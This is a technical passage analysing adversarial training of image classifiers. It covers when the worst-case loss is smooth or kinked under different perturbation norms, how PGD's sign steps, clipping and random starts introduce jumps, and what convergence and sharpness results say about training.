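*Sensitivity analysis for parametric nonlinear programming* (Pacaud, 2025) reviews a theorem by Anthony Fiacco, which has three conditions here. The gradients of the binding constraints must be linearly independent, which is always true for a box because they lie along different axes. There must be no idle entries. The loss must also curve downward in every direction that combines the free entries. If these conditions hold, a slight change in θ leaves the pressed entries where they are and moves the free ones smoothly. The free entries move at a speed of at most C_θx/c, as in Lemma 4, but c now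 measures curvature over the free entries only. If every entry is pressed, the curvature condition holds trivially and the attack does not move when θ changes slightly.

Pacaud notes that the condition on idle entries is unlikely to hold in practical problems, where constraints start and stop binding. An entry that leaves its limit continuously has to be idle at the moment it leaves. Robinson's Theorem 4.1 removes this condition but requires more curvature, because the loss must curve downward in every combination of the free and idle entries. The attack is then Lipschitz in θ, though its speed can change abruptly when an entry reaches or leaves a limit. Lipschitz continuity is enough for Lemma 1, so a loss that follows this attack is smooth.

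The stronger curvature condition is needed even in a box. Suppose two entries are near their upper limits, at distances a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 from them, and the loss is

θ₁a + θ₂b − (a² + b²)/2 − 2ab

At θ = (0, 0), the corner a = b = 0 is the only best attack, and the loss falls in every allowed direction. But the expression curves upward along a = −b, so Robinson's condition fails. For θ = (t, t) with a small t > 0, the single peak splits into two tied attacks, at (a, b) = (t, 0) and (0, t). Near these parameters, φ is half the square of the larger weight, with a kink along θ₁ = θ₂. Robinson gives a similar example in a wedge-shaped set.

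According to *Lipschitz stability of least-squares problems regularized by functions with C²-cone reducible conjugates* (2024), Robinson's two conditions are also necessary for what he calls strong regularity at an optimal solution. But they aren't necessary for φ to be smooth, because strong regularity guarantees stable solutions under every small perturbation of the problem, and changing the network's parameters produces only some of those perturbations. For example, the swish surface is smooth in its constant region, although the curvature condition fails there.

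The box is at a disadvantage with ReLU networks. Their logits are linear in δ as long as no unit switches on or off, and cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the loss never curves downward in δ between ReLU kinks. No free entry can then satisfy the curvature condition, and a stable attack must either have every entry pressed against its bound or lie at a ReLU kink, where the theorems don't apply. The sphere contributes a curvature term of −μ/ε, which can outweigh some upward curvature in the loss, but the flat faces of the box contribute nothing.

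### From a moving attack to a jump

The earlier loss θδ − cδ²/2 showed how continuous motion turns into a jump as c goes to 0. Its general form for one entry is

ℓ = gδ − (c/2)δ², with δ between −ε and ε

where g is the input gradient at the unaltered input, which depends on θ, and c > 0 is the downward curvature. The best attack is δ* = clip(g/c), and the exact loss is

φ = g²/(2c) if |g| ≤ cε, and φ = ε|g| − cε²/2 otherwise

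This is the Huber function, which statisticians use to make regression less sensitive to outliers. The entry is idle where the parabola meets the straight line, at |g| = cε. Fiacco's theorem doesn't apply there, but Robinson's does. As |g| increases past cε, the derivative of the attack with respect to g drops from 1/c to zero, while the attack itself changes continuously.

The attack crosses the whole interval as g goes from −cε to cε, so it jumps by 2ε only when c = 0. Branda (2023), in *Optimization with application in finance*, sets a version of the c = 0 case as an introductory exercise, which is to minimise px for x between 0 and b. The solution is x = 0 for positive p and x = b for negative p, and every x in the interval is a solution when p = 0.

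The same curvature changes the comparison between the two norms. Suppose the loss is g · δ − (c/2)‖δ‖₂² with ε = 0.1, the first gradient entry is 1, and the second changes sign. The table shows how far the L-infinity attack moves.

| c | Second entry of g from 0.01 to −0.01 | From 0.001 to −0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The L2 attack moves by 0.002 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second, for every value of c in the table. Its entries share one budget, so the large first entry of the gradient keeps the attack's direction nearly fixed. In the box, each entry has its own limit, so a large gradient entry does not stabilize the attack's other entries.

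If the loss curves upward, so that c is negative, the best attack jumps from one end of the interval to the other at g = 0. This jump does not depend on the shape of the set, because with a single entry the L2 ball and the L-infinity box are the same interval.

### L1 budgets and mixtures of norms

An L1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Against a linear classifier, the attacker uses the whole budget on the input number whose weight has the largest absolute value. The table compares the three norms for y = 1, and ‖θ‖∞ is that largest absolute value.

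| Budget | Best attack | Added to the negative margin | Kinks of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Change one entry by ε, against the sign of the largest weight | ε‖θ‖∞ | Where weights tie for the largest size |
| L2 | −εθ/‖θ‖₂ | ε‖θ‖₂ | Only at θ = 0 |
| L-infinity | −ε sign(θ) | ε‖θ‖₁ | Wherever a weight is zero |

The L1 set also has corners, but they cause kinks in different places. With ε = 0.1, changing θ from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) moves the L1 attack from one axis to the other, a distance of 0.14. The L2 attack moves by 0.001 and the L-infinity attack doesn't move.

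The Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Its balls are round for p between 1 and 2, but only slightly when p is close to 1. *Faster Rates for the Frank-Wolfe Method over Strongly-Convex Sets* (2014) shows that for p above 1 and up to 2, a ball of radius r in n dimensions is strongly convex with α = (p − 1)n^(1/2 − 1/p)/r. In 3,072 dimensions and for the same radius, the resulting bound on the attack's speed is about 8 times the L2 bound at p = 1.5 and about 270 times at p = 1.1.

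Some methods train against several norms at once, using either the average of the worst losses or the highest of them. Xiao and colleagues state that the kinks in both cases are the union of those for the single norms. This is right for the average, because the kinks are V-shaped and can't cancel, but it can fail for the highest loss. It fails, for example, for a linear model with two weights when the L1 budget is 1.5 and the L-infinity budget is 1. The L1 attack is worse when one weight is more than twice the size of the other, and the L-infinity attack is worse otherwise. Apart from the origin, φ has kinks only where one weight is twice the size of the other, and neither norm alone has a kink there.

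Strong concavity of the loss doesn't remove these kinks either, although Xiao and colleagues give a lemma claiming that it does. The union of the two sets isn't convex, so a strongly concave loss can still have two local maxima on it. For the loss θ · δ − 0.05‖δ‖₂² with θ₁ = 1, the best attack jumps from (1.5, 0) to (1, 1) as θ₂ rises through 0.4875. The set of sparse attacks, which may change only a few pixels, isn't convex either.

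Even an L2 perturbation set usually has corners in image experiments. Colour values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use only the part of the L2 ball that keeps the image valid. A pixel that is already completely black or white can change in only one direction, and this limit cuts the ball along a flat surface.

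## What sign steps, clipping and finite search add

Training uses the attack that PGD returns, and this attack can jump even when the best attack moves smoothly. On the L-infinity box, each PGD step computes the input gradient, takes its sign, adds a multiple of that sign to the attack and clips the result. A chain of continuous operations is continuous, so if the start and the number of steps are fixed, any jump must come from a discontinuity in one of these operations.

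### Clipping

Kanai and colleagues conjecture that the loss at PGD's L-infinity attacks is not smooth everywhere because the projection (the clipping step) "is not a continuous function". The remark is still in their March 2023 preprint, whose header lists an article in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* as the latest version.

The remark is wrong for the projection they define, which clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 8, clipping turns 7 and 9 into 7 and 8, so their difference shrinks from 2 to 1. Clipping never increases the difference between two values, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1. It does have a kink at each limit, where its slope drops from 1 to 0.

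The same holds for projection onto any closed convex set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* uses this property to analyse attacks that must also keep colour values between 0 and 1. For an L-infinity budget, clipping to the budget and to the colour range in either order gives the nearest allowed attack. For an L2 budget, applying the two projections in sequence generally does not give the nearest allowed attack, but the result is still continuous because neither projection moves two points further apart. Projection onto a nonconvex set can be discontinuous. If an attack may change only one entry, moving from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) switches the nearest allowed attack from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

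Clipping can even undo a jump. Suppose PGD takes ten steps of size 2 from zero with a budget of 8, and the first sign for one entry flips from positive to negative while the other nine stay positive. The entry still ends at 8, because the later steps carry it to the limit either way.

### The sign

The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Suppose the loss is linear in δ near an image, so that the input gradient is the same at every step. PGD starts from zero and takes ten steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. An entry of δ whose gradient is +10⁻⁹ reaches 8/255 after four steps and stays there. If a small change in θ turns this gradient into −10⁻⁹, the entry ends at −8/255 instead, a change of 16/255, which is the full width of the box.

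PGD is not to blame for this particular jump, since the best attack on a linear loss makes it too. The sign adds jumps of its own where the loss curves. Take the earlier one-entry loss gδ − (c/2)δ² with c = 1, whose best attack moves continuously with g, the input gradient at the unaltered input. Now run PGD for seven steps of size α = 2/255 from zero. For a small positive g, the first step goes to α, where the gradient is negative, so the second step returns to zero. After seven steps the attack is at α. For a small negative g it is at −α, so it jumps by 4/255 as g passes through zero. The PGD loss near this point is

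ψ = α|g| − α²/2

which has a kink where φ has none. With eight steps, the search would end at zero on both sides and the kink would disappear.

Rounding errors can have the same effect as a change in θ. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating Point* (2023) identifies relative error in input gradients, caused by limited numerical precision, as one of the fundamental reasons gradient attacks fail. If the error in a tiny gradient entry is larger than the entry, it can reverse the sign, and PGD then takes a full step in the wrong direction along that coordinate.

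*A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method* replaces the sign of g with tanh(ωg), which is continuous and has a slope of at most ω. With ω = 10,000, changing g from +10⁻⁹ to −10⁻⁹ in the linear example would move the entry by about 0.0000016, compared with 0.063 when using the sign.

### A finite set of attacks

From a fixed start, sign steps of fixed size can reach only finitely many points. In the linear example, every entry must be one of the nine values −8, −6, …, 8, in units of 1/255. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* calls this "a discrete set of options". Because there are gaps between these points, the attack found by sign steps either stays the same or jumps when θ changes. This is true even for an entry whose best value lies strictly between its limits and moves smoothly with θ.

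The finite set also explains why PGD often fails to settle. If the search returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same steps forever. The study found that this happens often on images where PGD fails to cause a misclassification, and that the search usually alternates between two points on the boundary. In one such cycle on a robust CIFAR-10 network, successive sign vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.7. No gradient entry was zero, so about 15% of the signs (roughly 460 of 3,072) flipped at every step.

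In a cycle between two attacks, entries that flip move back and forth by one step, and the rest must be held at a limit. With steps of 2/255, the two attacks would be about 0.17 apart in L2 distance. Training would use one or the other depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

### Raw gradients

Without the sign, PGD adds α times the input gradient itself. If the network is smooth, every operation is then continuous, and so is the map from θ to the attack after K steps. It can still be very steep. Let C_δδ be the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient in δ, and compare two runs from the same start with parameters θ₁ and θ₂. Each step multiplies the existing distance between the two attacks by at most 1 + αC_δδ, and the difference in parameters adds at most αC_θx‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. After K steps the attacks are therefore at most

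(C_θx/C_δδ) · [ (1 + αC_δδ)^K − 1 ] · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖

apart. The bound grows exponentially with K. The growth comes from regions where the loss curves upwards, since two searches that start on either side of a valley move apart. If the loss instead curves downwards by at least c everywhere and α is at most 1/C_δδ, each step shrinks the existing distance. The constant then never exceeds C_θx/c, however many steps PGD takes, which is the speed limit from Kanai and colleagues' Lemma 4.

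Continuity is not guaranteed for ReLU networks, because their input gradients jump. For the loss max(0, θ + δ), a raw gradient step from δ = 0 has length zero when θ is slightly negative and length α when θ is slightly positive.

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how taking the sign of the gradient affects an attack's strength. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for seven steps with a budget of 8/255, tuning the step size for each method. Because input gradients are small, raw gradient steps needed much larger step sizes than sign steps, and the search covered values from 1 to above 30,000. Even at 30,000, ten raw steps would separate the two attacks in the linear example by only 0.0006.

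| Method | Robust accuracy | Entries at a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw steps | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw steps, clipping only a copy | 42.88% | 70.6% |

With raw steps, many entries stayed close to their starting value of zero. Yang and colleagues credit the sign's advantage to its larger moves and support this with a theorem for a network with one hidden layer. The theorem gives only an upper bound on how much the loss can rise when the attack moves a given distance, so it can't show that larger moves produce larger gains.

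The third method in the table keeps a running sum of raw gradients and clips only a copy of it to produce an allowed attack. It beat the sign steps even though fewer entries reached a limit. So a strong L-infinity attack doesn't need the sign of the gradient, and on a smooth network this method's attack would also be continuous in θ.

### Jumps in the PGD loss

A change of attack is most harmful when it leads to a different peak. In the earlier two-peak example, with loss −4(δ² − 1/4)² + θδ, suppose PGD always starts at δ = 0.1 and takes enough small steps to reach a peak. The input gradient at the start is θ + 0.384, so PGD climbs to the right-hand peak when θ is above −0.384 and to the left-hand peak when θ is below it. But the left-hand peak is higher for every negative θ, so PGD reaches the lower peak whenever θ is between −0.384 and 0.

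| θ | PGD's attack | PGD loss ψ | Exact loss φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.523 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.473 | −0.097 | 0.102 |
| Just above −0.384 | 0.442 | −0.182 | 0.200 |
| Just below −0.384 | −0.542 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| −0.5 | −0.554 | 0.264 | 0.264 |

ψ jumps by 0.38 at θ = −0.384, where φ is smooth, but is smooth at θ = 0, where φ has its kink.

The gradient of the loss in θ at a fixed attack is δ, so training subtracts γδ̂ from θ. While PGD stays on the right-hand peak, δ̂ is positive and θ falls. With γ = 0.1 and a start at θ = 0.1, θ passes the minimum of φ at θ = 0 on the second step and crosses −0.384 on the eleventh. There the attack changes sides and pushes θ back up. θ then oscillates between about −0.43 and −0.33, where φ is around 0.2. As θ falls from 0 to −0.384, the recorded training loss falls from 0 to −0.18 while the worst-case loss rises from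 0 to 0.20.

Raw gradient steps replace the jump with a steep slope. At θ = −0.384 the start lies exactly at the bottom of the valley, and each raw step of size 0.1 multiplies a small displacement from it by 1.35. The attack's result after 10 steps moves 5.5 per unit of θ, rising to 118 after 20 steps and about 49,000 after 40, while the two peaks move less than 0.2. For training steps of ordinary length, a continuous function this steep is hardly different from one that jumps.

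Kanai and colleagues mention this second problem. They note that the loss can be locally smooth if each update uses the local maximum near the previous attack, but that training may use a different maximum each time. Ordinary PGD starts afresh whenever an image comes up again, so nothing keeps it near the previous attack. Their conjecture about PGD's L-infinity loss is therefore probably right, though switching between maxima and the sign steps are better reasons for it than the projection.

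### Random starts

Suppose PGD starts at a point drawn uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1. For small θ, the valley is at about δ = −θ/4, and runs that start to the right of it end at the right-hand peak. Averaged over all starting points, the training gradient is about θ/4. It passes through zero continuously at θ = 0, whereas the gradient of φ jumps there from −1/2 to 1/2. Training therefore drifts towards the true minimum on average.

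The drawback is noise, because even at θ = 0 each update uses an attack of +1/2 or −1/2. With γ = 0.1, θ ends up varying around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, whereas training on exact attacks would keep it within 0.05 of zero.

The drift toward the minimum of φ depends on the example's symmetry. Suppose the pixel is so dark that δ can't go below −0.6, and PGD draws its starts uniformly from the remaining interval. The peaks near θ = 0 stay where they were, and φ is still lowest at 0. But 62.5% of the starts now lead to the right-hand peak, and random starts weight each peak by the share of starts that reach it, regardless of its height. The mean gradient at θ = 0 is therefore 0.125 instead of zero, and on average training settles near θ = −0.42, where φ is about 0.22.

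Averaging over starts does not remove every jump either. In the symmetric version, the right-hand peak disappears at θ = −0.77. Just before that, 36% of starts still reach it, and the loss there is 0.75 lower than at the left-hand peak. Once it disappears, those starts all go to the left-hand peak, and the average PGD loss jumps by 0.27.

A random start can affect the attack even when there is only one peak. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) ran PGD for 40 steps, using steps of ε/40 from the clean image and 2ε/40 from random starts so that every pixel could reach every allowed value. With steps of ε/40, a perturbation entry that starts at −ε can get no further than zero, even if its gradient sign never changes. Half of all random starts would leave an entry with a constant gradient sign short of its limit. With the seven larger steps that Mądry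 and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, only one in eight would.

These differences hardly affect robust accuracy. When Yang and colleagues repeated their sign attacks five times from random starts, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.14 percentage points on any network.

### What the training update leaves out

The update holds the attack fixed, but ψ also changes because the attack depends on θ. Where that dependence is differentiable, the chain rule gives

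∇ψ(θ) = ∇θ ℓ(θ, x + δ̂) + (dδ̂/dθ)ᵀ ∇δ ℓ(θ, x + δ̂)

and training uses only the first term. The second term is zero if the search has reached a local maximum that moves smoothly with θ. Inside the set, the input gradient is zero there. On the sphere, the gradient points outward while the attack moves sideways. In the box, entries pressed against a limit don't move, and the gradient is zero for the entries that do.

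An unfinished search gives no such guarantee. For the loss θδ − δ²/2, with small θ and raw steps of size 0.1 from zero, the exact gradient of φ is θ, and the other two approach it at different rates:

| Steps | Training update uses | True gradient of ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10θ | 0.19θ |
| 10 | 0.65θ | 0.88θ |
| 40 | 0.99θ | 1.00θ |

The update in this example is too small, but an update can also have the wrong sign. This happens with the loss θδ − 0.075θ², where δ is between −1 and 1 and the attack takes a single raw gradient step of size 0.1 from zero. The attack is 0.1θ, so ψ is 0.025θ² and has gradient 0.05θ. The gradient with the attack held fixed is 0.1θ − 0.15θ = −0.05θ. A training step from any small nonzero θ therefore moves θ away from zero and raises both ψ and φ.

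Searches on real networks often stop early. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* ran APGD for up to 500 iterations on 88 CIFAR-10 images. The default iteration limit in AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks, was mostly too low for the search to reach its highest loss, and even 500 iterations could be too few. Adversarial training usually runs each search for around ten steps.

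With sign steps the second term is also zero, but here because the attack doesn't move between jumps. The update is then the exact gradient of ψ, even if the search is unfinished, but it contains no information about the jumps. Differentiating through PGD wouldn't add this information, because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at its jump. Similarly, for sign steps from a fixed start, the sharpness that Feng and Paudice measure with frozen attacks is the exact sharpness of ψ between jumps, and it can be low right next to a jump.

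With random starts, the mean update can differ from the gradient of the mean loss even if every search reaches a peak. In the symmetric two-peak example, the mean PGD loss near θ = 0 is about 3θ²/16, so its gradient is 3θ/8, but the mean update is θ/4. The difference of θ/8 arises because the valley moves left as θ rises above zero, so more starts reach the higher peak and the mean loss rises. The update omits this effect because it holds each attack fixed.

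## What the kinks do to the course of training

Near a minimum of a smooth loss, the gradient shrinks, so training steps get shorter even if the step size γ stays fixed. If the minimum is at a kink, the gradient can stay large on both sides, and a fixed step size then carries the parameters across the minimum repeatedly.

### Crossing a kink

For φ(θ) = |θ|, every step moves θ by exactly the step size γ. Once θ reaches a value a between 0 and γ, it alternates between a and a − γ. The loss then alternates between a and γ − a, so its average is γ/2 whatever the value of a. Halving the step size halves this average. Steps that shrink slowly towards zero, for example as γ/√t at step t, bring θ to the minimum.

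A narrow bend has the same effect as a kink. The earlier loss θδ − cδ²/2 with c = 0.01 gives a smooth φ whose slope rises from −1 to 1 between θ = −0.01 and θ = 0.01. With a training step of γ = 0.1, θ can still bounce between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. With γ = 0.01, which is below the descent lemma's limit of 0.02, θ settles at zero. So the width of the bend relative to the training step matters more than whether φ is smooth.

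### How many images switch together

A batch gradient is an average, so when the attack on one image switches, only that image's share of the gradient changes. In a batch of 128, the bound from Liu and colleagues limits the jump to at most 2εC_θx/128.

Many small kinks in different places add up to a nearly smooth curve. Suppose 128 images have the losses |θ − aᵢ|, with the aᵢ spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope of the average loss then rises from −1 to 1 in 128 jumps of 1/64 each, staying close to the slope of θ²/2. If every aᵢ is zero instead, the average loss is |θ|, and training bounces back and forth across zero by the full step.

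In a linear classifier with an L-infinity budget, every image's loss has its kinks in the same places, where a weight is zero. When a weight changes sign, one entry of every image's attack flips at once, so a larger batch doesn't make the jump in the slope smaller. For a neural network, the number of attacks that switch in the same step has to be measured.

### A convergence rate that allows for kinks

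φ is weakly convex if the loss is smooth in θ with the same constant L for every attack. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges…*, proved a convergence rate for ordinary training steps on such functions.

They first needed a measure of progress, since the gradient of |θ| has length 1 even at a distance of 0.000001 from the minimum. They used the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of φ:

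φ_λ(θ) = the minimum over z of [ φ(z) + ‖z − θ‖²/(2λ) ]

Let θ̂ be the z that attains the minimum. The envelope's gradient is (θ − θ̂)/λ. If this gradient is short, θ is close to a point θ̂ where φ is no higher than at θ and has a subgradient no longer than this gradient. For |θ| and λ = 1, the envelope is the Huber function from the loss θδ − δ²/2. At θ = 0.05, the envelope's gradient is 0.05, while the gradient of |θ| is 1.

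The proof takes λ = 1/(2L) and follows the distance to θ̂:

1. Weak convexity implies that every subgradient g of φ at θ satisfies g · (θ − θ̂) ≥ L‖θ − θ̂‖².
2. A training step of size γ therefore changes the expected squared distance to θ̂ from ‖θ − θ̂‖² to at most (1 − 2γL)‖θ − θ̂‖² + γ²G², where G² bounds the mean squared length of the noisy gradients.
3. The step thus brings θ closer to θ̂, on average, whenever ‖θ − θ̂‖² exceeds γG²/(2L). It may still raise φ.

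Adding up the effect of T steps gives

the average squared length of the envelope's gradient ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + 2LG²γ

where Δ is the initial value of the envelope minus the minimum of φ. With a fixed γ, the first term fades and the second remains. If γ is proportional to 1/√T, both terms shrink as 1/√T, so the length itself shrinks as T^(−1/4). Halving it takes 16 times as many steps. *Stochastic model-based minimization of weakly convex functions* (2018) obtains the same rate for a much wider family of methods.

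Davis and Drusvyatskiy note that the rate is the same as for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth loss, so the kinks don't worsen the guarantee when the gradients are noisy. They do worsen it when the gradients are exact, because the descent lemma then guarantees that halving the gradient on a smooth loss takes only four times as many steps, while the subgradient bound still requires 16 times as many.

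### How accurate the attacks must be

The proof requires each training gradient to be, on average, a subgradient of φ, so the attacks must be global maxima. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) relaxes this to attacks whose loss is within τ of the maximum. This lowers the right-hand side of step 1 by τ, which adds 4Lτ to the bound on the squared gradient.

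That condition is demanding. If L is 400 and PGD's loss falls short of the maximum by 0.01 on average, the extra term is 16, and the theorem can't guarantee an envelope gradient shorter than 4, however long training continues. Reducing that length by a factor of 10 requires reducing the average shortfall by a factor of 100.

*Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) points out that when the inner problem isn't concave, parameters and an attack can satisfy the first-order conditions of both the inner and outer problems yet have no relation to the critical points of φ. The paper instead replaces the loss around the unaltered input with a polynomial that an algorithm can maximise exactly. With a linear approximation and an L2 budget of ε, the attack's error is at most ε² times the Lipschitz constant of the input gradient. Halving the budget therefore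 divides this bound by at least four, which makes small budgets much easier to analyse.

### A dataset on which the loss keeps rising again

Even with perfect attacks and exact gradients, kinks can do a lot of damage. Feng and Paudice prove this for a linear classifier with logistic loss and an L-infinity budget ε between 0 and 2. Their Theorem 4.2 states that for every number of steps T above 64/ε, there is a dataset with the following properties. Some linear classifier gets it right under every allowed attack, yet for every constant step size γ, gradient descent from θ = 0 has two problems:

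- after T steps, φ is still at least log(1 + ε/192);
- if training continues indefinitely, infinitely many steps raise φ.

The dataset is a single example with label 1 and 16T⁴ + 1 input numbers. The first number is 2 and the others are all 1/q, where q = 4T². Since the L-infinity attack lowers the classifier's score by ε‖θ‖₁, the loss is

φ = log(1 + e^(−M)), with M = θ · x − ε‖θ‖₁

Let p be the probability of the wrong class under attack. Each training step adds γp(xᵢ − ε sign(θᵢ)) to weight i, with sign(0) = 0. The first weight always grows, because its input, 2, is larger than ε. The other inputs are 1/q, which is smaller than ε, so the attacker can reverse their signs, and the best value for their weights is zero. But each step moves a positive weight down by γp(ε − 1/q) and a negative one up by γp(ε + 1/q), so these weights keep crossing zero.

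The table follows training for ε = 1, T = 65 and γ = 0.01. The example then has 285,610,001 input numbers.

| Step | First weight | Each other weight | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0000003 | 84 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 2.86 million |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0000015 | 422 |
| 4 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 2.86 million |
| 65 | 0.65 | 0.000038 | 10,900 |

No single weight moves far, but more than 285 million of them cross their kinks in the same step. Without an attack the example is trivial, because one step with γ = 10 reduces the loss to about 10⁻¹¹.

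A smaller γ doesn't help within T steps. The proof treats small and large steps separately. With the numbers in the table, the crossings keep φ at 16 or more after 65 steps for any γ of at least about 0.015. With a smaller γ, the first weight is below 1 after 65 steps. The other weights never increase M, so M is also below 1 and φ is above 0.31. The theorem's lower bound is only 0.005 for ε = 1, so its constant is very loose.

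The second claim concerns the late stage of training, when φ is close to zero and p hardly changes between steps. Suppose the small weights start positive, become negative after one step and return to positive after the next. They go down by γp(ε − 1/q) and then up by γp(ε + 1/q), so each ends 2γp/q higher than it started. Each unit of positive small weight reduces the margin by ε − 1/q, so the q² small weights together lower M by 2γp(εq − 1). Over the same two steps, the first weight raises M by only 2γp(2 − ε)². M therefore falls, and at least one of the two steps must have raised φ. Feng and Paudice show that such crossings recur forever. They contrast this with an earlier theorem on clean logistic regression, where the loss can fluctuate at first but falls at every step after some point.

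The first claim applies only to very high-dimensional inputs, with almost 19 million dimensions in the smallest case. Doubling T multiplies the dimension by 16, and the dataset also depends on T. For any fixed dataset, φ still tends to zero at a rate of about 1/t, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem therefore rules out a guaranteed convergence rate that holds for all datasets, but it does not rule out convergence.

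The second claim can hold at realistic sizes. If the strong input is b and there are n weak inputs of size a, the same calculation predicts endless increases whenever

n · a(ε − a) > (b − ε)²

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers. With a budget of 8/255, one input at 0.5 and the rest at a quarter of the budget, the left side is 0.57 and the right side is 0.22. This requires the weak inputs to share their kinks, and real images are less uniform. Still, a linear classifier for images may well have many weights whose best value under attack is zero.

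### The direction still converges

A linear classifier's predictions and robustness depend only on the direction of θ. Feng and Paudice's Theorem 3.1 shows that this direction converges for every constant step size, provided some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly under every allowed attack. The limit is the robust max-margin direction, the unit vector with the largest worst-case margin over all training examples and attacks. Earlier work had proved this only for step sizes exponentially small in the dimension.

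In the one-example dataset, the limit is (1, 0, …, 0). The first weight grows without bound, while none of the other weights ever exceeds γ(ε + 1/q) in size, so the first weight eventually dominates θ. This can take a very long time. At step 64 of the run in the table, the first weight is 0.64, while the other weights together have an L2 norm of about 168.

Even on easier data, the direction converges slowly. Its distance from the limit shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (log log t)/(log t), and Feng and Paudice give a dataset of two points in the plane for which this rate is exact. The ratio is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. Kinks don't cause the slow convergence in that example, since both weights stay positive from the first step onwards. The second input of one point equals the budget exactly, so the attack cancels it and only the other point continues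 to increase the second weight.

### Do long gradients mean that training has failed?

Liu and colleagues argue that kinks prevent the gradient from vanishing. Their Theorem 2 covers stochastic gradient descent with exact attacks, unbiased gradients of bounded variance and a step size of 1/(C_θθ√T). For large T and any k ≥ 2, the theorem limits the fraction of steps where the norm of φ's gradient exceeds kεC_θx to less than 4/(k² − 2k + 4).

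The formula contains an algebra error. The proof derives the condition that the long-run average of g²/2 − 2εC_θx g is at most zero, where g is the gradient's length. This condition limits the share of steps with gradients longer than kεC_θx to 4/(k − 2)², a bound that is informative only when k is above 4. For example, a run with g = 4εC_θx at every step meets the derived condition, but the printed formula with k = 3 would allow gradients longer than 3εC_θx in at most 57% of steps. The proof also replaces the average length of the noisy gradients with the length of their average, which can be much shorter.

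Even the corrected theorem gives only an upper bound, so it can't show that gradients stay large. The gradient of |θ| does stay large, but Davis and Drusvyatskiy's result shows why this doesn't have to mean that training fails. Liu and colleagues' assumptions satisfy the conditions of that result, and their step size also shrinks as 1/√T. Training therefore approaches nearly stationary points of φ, in the sense of the Moreau envelope, even if the gradient at the current parameters never becomes small.

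Liu and colleagues also measured gradients while training a ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with several L-infinity budgets. The budget had opposite effects early and late:

- During the first 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave shorter gradients. The parameters moved less and the error under attack fell more slowly.
- During the last 2,000 updates, larger budgets gave longer gradients. After clean training the gradient was almost zero.

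The slow start has a plausible cause in linear models. If the attacker's budget is large enough to turn an input into all zeros, the loss on that input is at least log K for K classes, whatever the weights are. All-zero weights, which ignore the input, already achieve this loss. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this result and suggest that networks, whose weights start close to zero, can get stuck in a similar way.

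They interpret the long gradients at the end as a sign that the model is still bouncing around. Kinks could be the cause, but they measured the gradients on single batches, and single-batch gradients can stay long even at the exact minimum of a smooth loss. Suppose two images have losses (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2. Their average is lowest at θ = 0, where its gradient is zero, but each image's own gradient has length 1 there. Larger budgets make the training set harder to fit, so more of these conflicts are likely to remain at the end. Measuring the gradient over the whole training set with a much smaller step size would help distinguish the two explanations.

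### Does adversarial training find sharper minima?

The sharpness results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix for their trained networks and found that these eigenvalues rose consistently with the budget. Feng and Paudice found that sharpness falls well below its clean-training level in adversarially trained networks.

They followed sharpness through training with exact full-batch gradients. In clean training with a constant step size γ, sharpness typically rises to 2/γ, the limit given by the descent lemma, and then hovers around it, a behavior called the edge of stability. In adversarial training, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend. This happened in four types of network, under L2 and L-infinity attacks, and with both the fast gradient sign method and PGD. Random perturbations of the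 same images gave curves like those of clean training, so the cause isn't simply that the training inputs change at every step.

| | Liu and colleagues | Feng and Paudice |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | All of CIFAR-10 | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes |
| Optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Full-batch gradient descent |
| Step size | Cut from 0.1 to 0.001 during training | Constant |
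| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Largest L-infinity budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Comparison | Final networks with different budgets | Each run over time, against 2/γ |
| Attacks during the sharpness measurement | Frozen | Frozen |

The loss function may explain most of the disagreement. The second derivative of squared error with respect to the network's output is constant, however well the network fits. For two-class cross-entropy it is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the wrong class. This is 0.21 for p = 0.3 but 0.01 for p = 0.01. Clean training with cross-entropy makes the network very confident on its training images, which lowers the sharpness. Adversarial training with a large budget leaves it less confident. Clean networks would therefore be flatter than adversarially trained ones under cross-entropy but not under squared error.

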